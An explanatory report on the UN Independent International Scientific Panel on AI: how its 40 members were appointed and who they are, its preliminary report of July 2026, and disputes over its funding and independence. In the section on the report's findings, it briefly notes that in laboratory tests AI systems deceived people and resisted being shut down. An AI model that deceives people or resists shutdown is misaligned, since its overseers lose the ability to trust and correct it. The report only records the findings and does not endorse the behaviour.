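Mishra and Manger were most worried about funding. The UN was cutting staff, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on donations. They wanted clear rules for vetting donors, so that technology companies could not use financial support to gain political influence. The Resolution requires the UN to publish contributions but neither allows nor forbids it to refuse them over concerns about such influence.

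They also considered the timetable slow. The first full Dialogue was set for July 2026, almost two years after the Compact, which they called "an eternity in AI timelines". The launch meeting in September 2025 filled part of the gap, but it was informal and had no report from the Panel to discuss. The Secretary-General might have started a panel sooner on his own, as the Advisory Body's plan seemed to allow, but that panel would have lacked the authority that a resolution gave the Panel.

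Civil society groups had further complaints. GPD wanted formal links to the UN's human rights bodies and a larger role for outsiders in selecting the experts. The Resolution includes neither. Mishra and Manger also thought civil society's part in the negotiation had been limited, and recalled that many groups had seen little evidence of how their comments affected the Compact. The scientists' influence is also hard to trace. The UN published many of the submissions and most of the drafts, but the co-facilitators never published an account of which comments they had accepted or why.

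## How the new panel was appointed and what it has produced

Guterres opened the call for Panel candidates on 25 September 2025, the day the UN launched the Dialogue in New York, and closed it on 31 October. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, he asked for expertise in core AI fields such as machine learning, robotics and AI safety, in applications such as health and climate, or in related subjects such as ethics and governance. The Advisory Body's call had not put technical research first.

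The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel. At most 1.5 per cent succeeded, compared with roughly 2 per cent for the Advisory Body. The selectors first assessed each candidate's expertise in AI and related fields. They then looked for a mix of disciplines, regions and genders and considered governments' nominations. As with the Advisory Body, the UN gives no reasons for individual choices.

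ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Guterres called their review independent in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. However, the same three UN bodies supply the Panel's secretariat, and the UN's account of the selection mentions no scientific academy or outside jury.

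### A vote on the whole list

Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February for three years, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly had adopted the Resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

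The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind", according to the UN summary of the meeting. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The complaint about regulation is weak, because the Panel cannot set rules or even recommend them. The summary records no American objection to a particular candidate, and two of the 40 members are American.

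Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. This description fits Andrei Neznamov, the Panel's only Russian member and a managing director at Sberbank. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39. The summary does not include reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

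Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, all close partners of the United States, joined a European Union statement that welcomed the Panel and called on its members to protect their independence. The British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

### Who the 40 are

The table sorts the names on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page by the rules used earlier for the Advisory Body.

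| Group | Advisory Body (39) | Panel (40) |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | 9 (23%) | 27 (68%) |
| Company and foundation researchers | 2 (5%) | 3 (8%) |
| Academics in other subjects | 7 (18%) | 5 (13%) |
| Officials | 9 (23%) | 0 |
| Executives | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Advocates, founders and independents | 6 (15%) | 0 |
| Hard to classify | 0 | 3 (8%) |

The three members who are hard to classify are Román Orús, a physicist who works on quantum computing and AI; Leslie Teo, an economist who directs AI products at AI Singapore, a national programme; and Haitao Song, an AI expert for whom the UN lists no post. If all three count as AI scientists, the total rises to 30, or 75 per cent. With or without them, AI scientists make up at least two thirds of the Panel, compared with less than a quarter of the Advisory Body.

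The academics in other subjects include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the children's rights researcher Sonia Livingstone and the physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz. They also include Neznamov, who has a post at a research institute as well as his job at the bank, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who is a professor at Columbia University.

The Resolution bars UN employees but not government officials. The selectors chose no officials, though some members have official roles. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

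Companies kept about the same share of seats. Five members of the Advisory Body (13 per cent) worked for companies that develop or host AI. At least six members of the Panel (15 per cent) have posts at companies that develop it: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Sberbank and the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. The table understates the Panel's share because it lists Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, as an AI scientist, since he is also a professor at Stanford.

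The regional balance changed little too. Fifteen of the Panel's 40 members, or 38 per cent, come from the Western European and Others Group, compared with 37 per cent of the Advisory Body. This count includes Türkiye, which votes with the group in UN elections. Africa's share rose from 16 to 20 per cent. None of the nine AI scientists on the Advisory Body worked at a US university, but seven of the 27 on the Panel do, and five of those seven have other nationalities. Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members on the Panel, so the limit of two per affiliation may have had some effect.

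No member of the Advisory Body sits on the Panel. The UN has not published a list of applicants, so it is unclear whether any Advisory Body members applied. Amandeep Singh Gill is the only person with a formal role in both. He coordinates the Panel's secretariat but is not a Panel member.

At their first meeting, online on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists in the world, had chaired the international report on AI safety, and Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. By contrast, none of the Advisory Body's four leading members was an AI scientist. Guterres told the meeting that the Advisory Body's work had been "policy-oriented" and that the Panel's was scientific, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

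### Four months to write a report

The Panel had to produce something before the first Dialogue in July. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June how the Panel worked, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. Members ranked seven working groups by preference and joined those where they felt most useful. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After the whole Panel met in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a smaller team to handle urgent editorial decisions.

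In Madrid the members also decided how to handle a member's strong disagreement with a conclusion. Each member would read the finished text and either sign it or have their disagreement recorded at the end. Nobody could veto the majority's view. Bengio said that no member chose to have a disagreement recorded.

The rule is clearer than the Advisory Body's, which had no procedure for recording dissent. But it has a similar weakness, because members with smaller disagreements must either formally object to the report or stay silent about them. Ressa told the Assembly that governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because a text that 40 people agree on moves towards the centre.

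The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN had promised the first annual report for that month, but the Panel postponed it to 2027, in time for the second Dialogue, planned for New York that May. Bengio said there had been too little time for a comprehensive assessment. Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks, using figures that ran to May.

### What the preliminary report found

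The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The report's seven subjects match the panel's working groups: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual wellbeing and child safety; and governance.

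Ressa presented three main findings to journalists on 1 July. She said that progress was accelerating, power was becoming concentrated, and nobody could guarantee control of the most advanced systems. As evidence of accelerating progress, she cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI. The best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

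On concentration, she said that the United States had 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest computing clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91 per cent of these models. On control, she reported that in laboratory tests AI systems had deceived people and resisted being shut down.

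Bengio went further in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Advisory Body had mentioned such dangers mostly in footnotes and in its conditions for a future agency. The Panel has many more AI scientists, which may explain part of the change, but AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the reports.

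The Panel was more cautious about the economy. Ressa said that forecasts of AI's economic effects differed by a factor of ten, and according to the report, the evidence on jobs and growth does not yet support firm conclusions. Bengio told journalists that studies had found a small effect on employment, larger among young people, but that many of them were a year or two old. The report describes this delay as a dilemma for governments, because it may be too late to act if they wait for conclusive evidence, but they may prepare for harms that never occur if they act early.

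Some subjects received more attention at the launch than in the report. Bengio spoke at length to journalists about AI systems that design their own successors, though he had told the Assembly that the report covers this topic only "very briefly". He presented it as one plausible scenario and said he did not know whether it would happen.

### The line between evidence and advice

Journalists repeatedly asked why the report contained no recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, one from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the American government had just allowed Anthropic to restore two models after ordering it to disable them. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. People who had seen governments argue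 over the IPCC's summaries had advised the members to keep science and policy separate.

The separation is not complete. Ressa said the report's "strongest directional claim" was that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people online rather than individual pieces of content, which is close to policy advice. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* says the Panel proposed a Global AI Fund run with the UN's help. If that reading is right, the Panel has revived one of the Advisory Body's recommendations despite the co-chairs' assurances.

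Many governments wanted advice from the Panel. At the June meeting, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", particularly for developing countries. India's delegate wanted the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate, avoid prescribing policy and give equal attention to AI's benefits. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and the labour market. Ressa listed several subjects the Panel had already discussed, including the environment and child safety, which were also on the EU's list.

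The ban on military subjects has caused confusion even at the top of the UN. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told a journalist who asked about AI in Gaza that he hoped the Panel would clarify how armed forces were using the technology. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the report did not cover military applications because the mandate excludes them. The report does discuss cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists, as well as armies, can carry out.

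### The plan for Geneva

The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The Panel was to present its findings there, and El Salvador's delegate told the Assembly in June that the organisers were also looking for ways to use them in the thematic discussions. The Panel's report covered seven subjects, and governments had five days to study it between its publication and the meeting.

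The Dialogue is not a regulatory body, and the Resolution leaves even the search for "common understandings" to the 2027 meeting. Ressa therefore overstated what the Geneva meeting could do when she told journalists that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Neither the Panel's page about the report nor an early critique of it, published on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue was due to end, records any government decision made because of the findings.

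### Independence in practice

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), one of them a former member of the Advisory Body, wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they had no evidence that outside interests had captured the Panel, but that the public had too little information to judge. The Panel's preliminary report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not say how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. All but Spain had also supported the Advisory Body.

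Funding was a problem from the start. In February, a journalist pointed out that the UN was short of cash and that the Resolution provided no new funds. Guterres replied that he had no doubt funding could be found. In June, Bengio asked governments in the Assembly to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid. Having to ask governments for travel money gives the panel a reason to keep them satisfied, though it doesn't necessarily put the panel under their influence.

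Members must declare their interests to the UN. Ressa told the Assembly that they do so continuously, and that the Panel also has confidentiality rules and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. As of early July, the UN had not published any individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compared this practice with those of the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They called for the Panel's declarations to be published and for a committee to review them.

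The report warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues also said it relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. They thought it gave more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to existing harms, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. The Panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers can't tell whether this emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests. Ressa confirmed that the safety report Bengio chaired was an important source.

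Governments can filter the IPCC's summary, but the Resolution gives them no such power over the Panel's findings, so Tucker and colleagues' concern that they might be able to filter those findings is less persuasive than their others. The UN states that its own officials do not review or approve the findings either.

Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and turned to the UN's inter-agency group instead. In practice, Gill and his staff at that office coordinate the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN describes the secretariat's role as logistical and administrative, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which could include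 research or drafting.

Oweke also doubted whether the Panel could stay independent of industry, since four members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This is one newspaper's allegation, and a donor's investment in a company does not show that anyone changed a finding. But the Panel assesses both companies' technology, and outsiders can do little to check the allegation without published donation amounts, conditions and declarations of interest.
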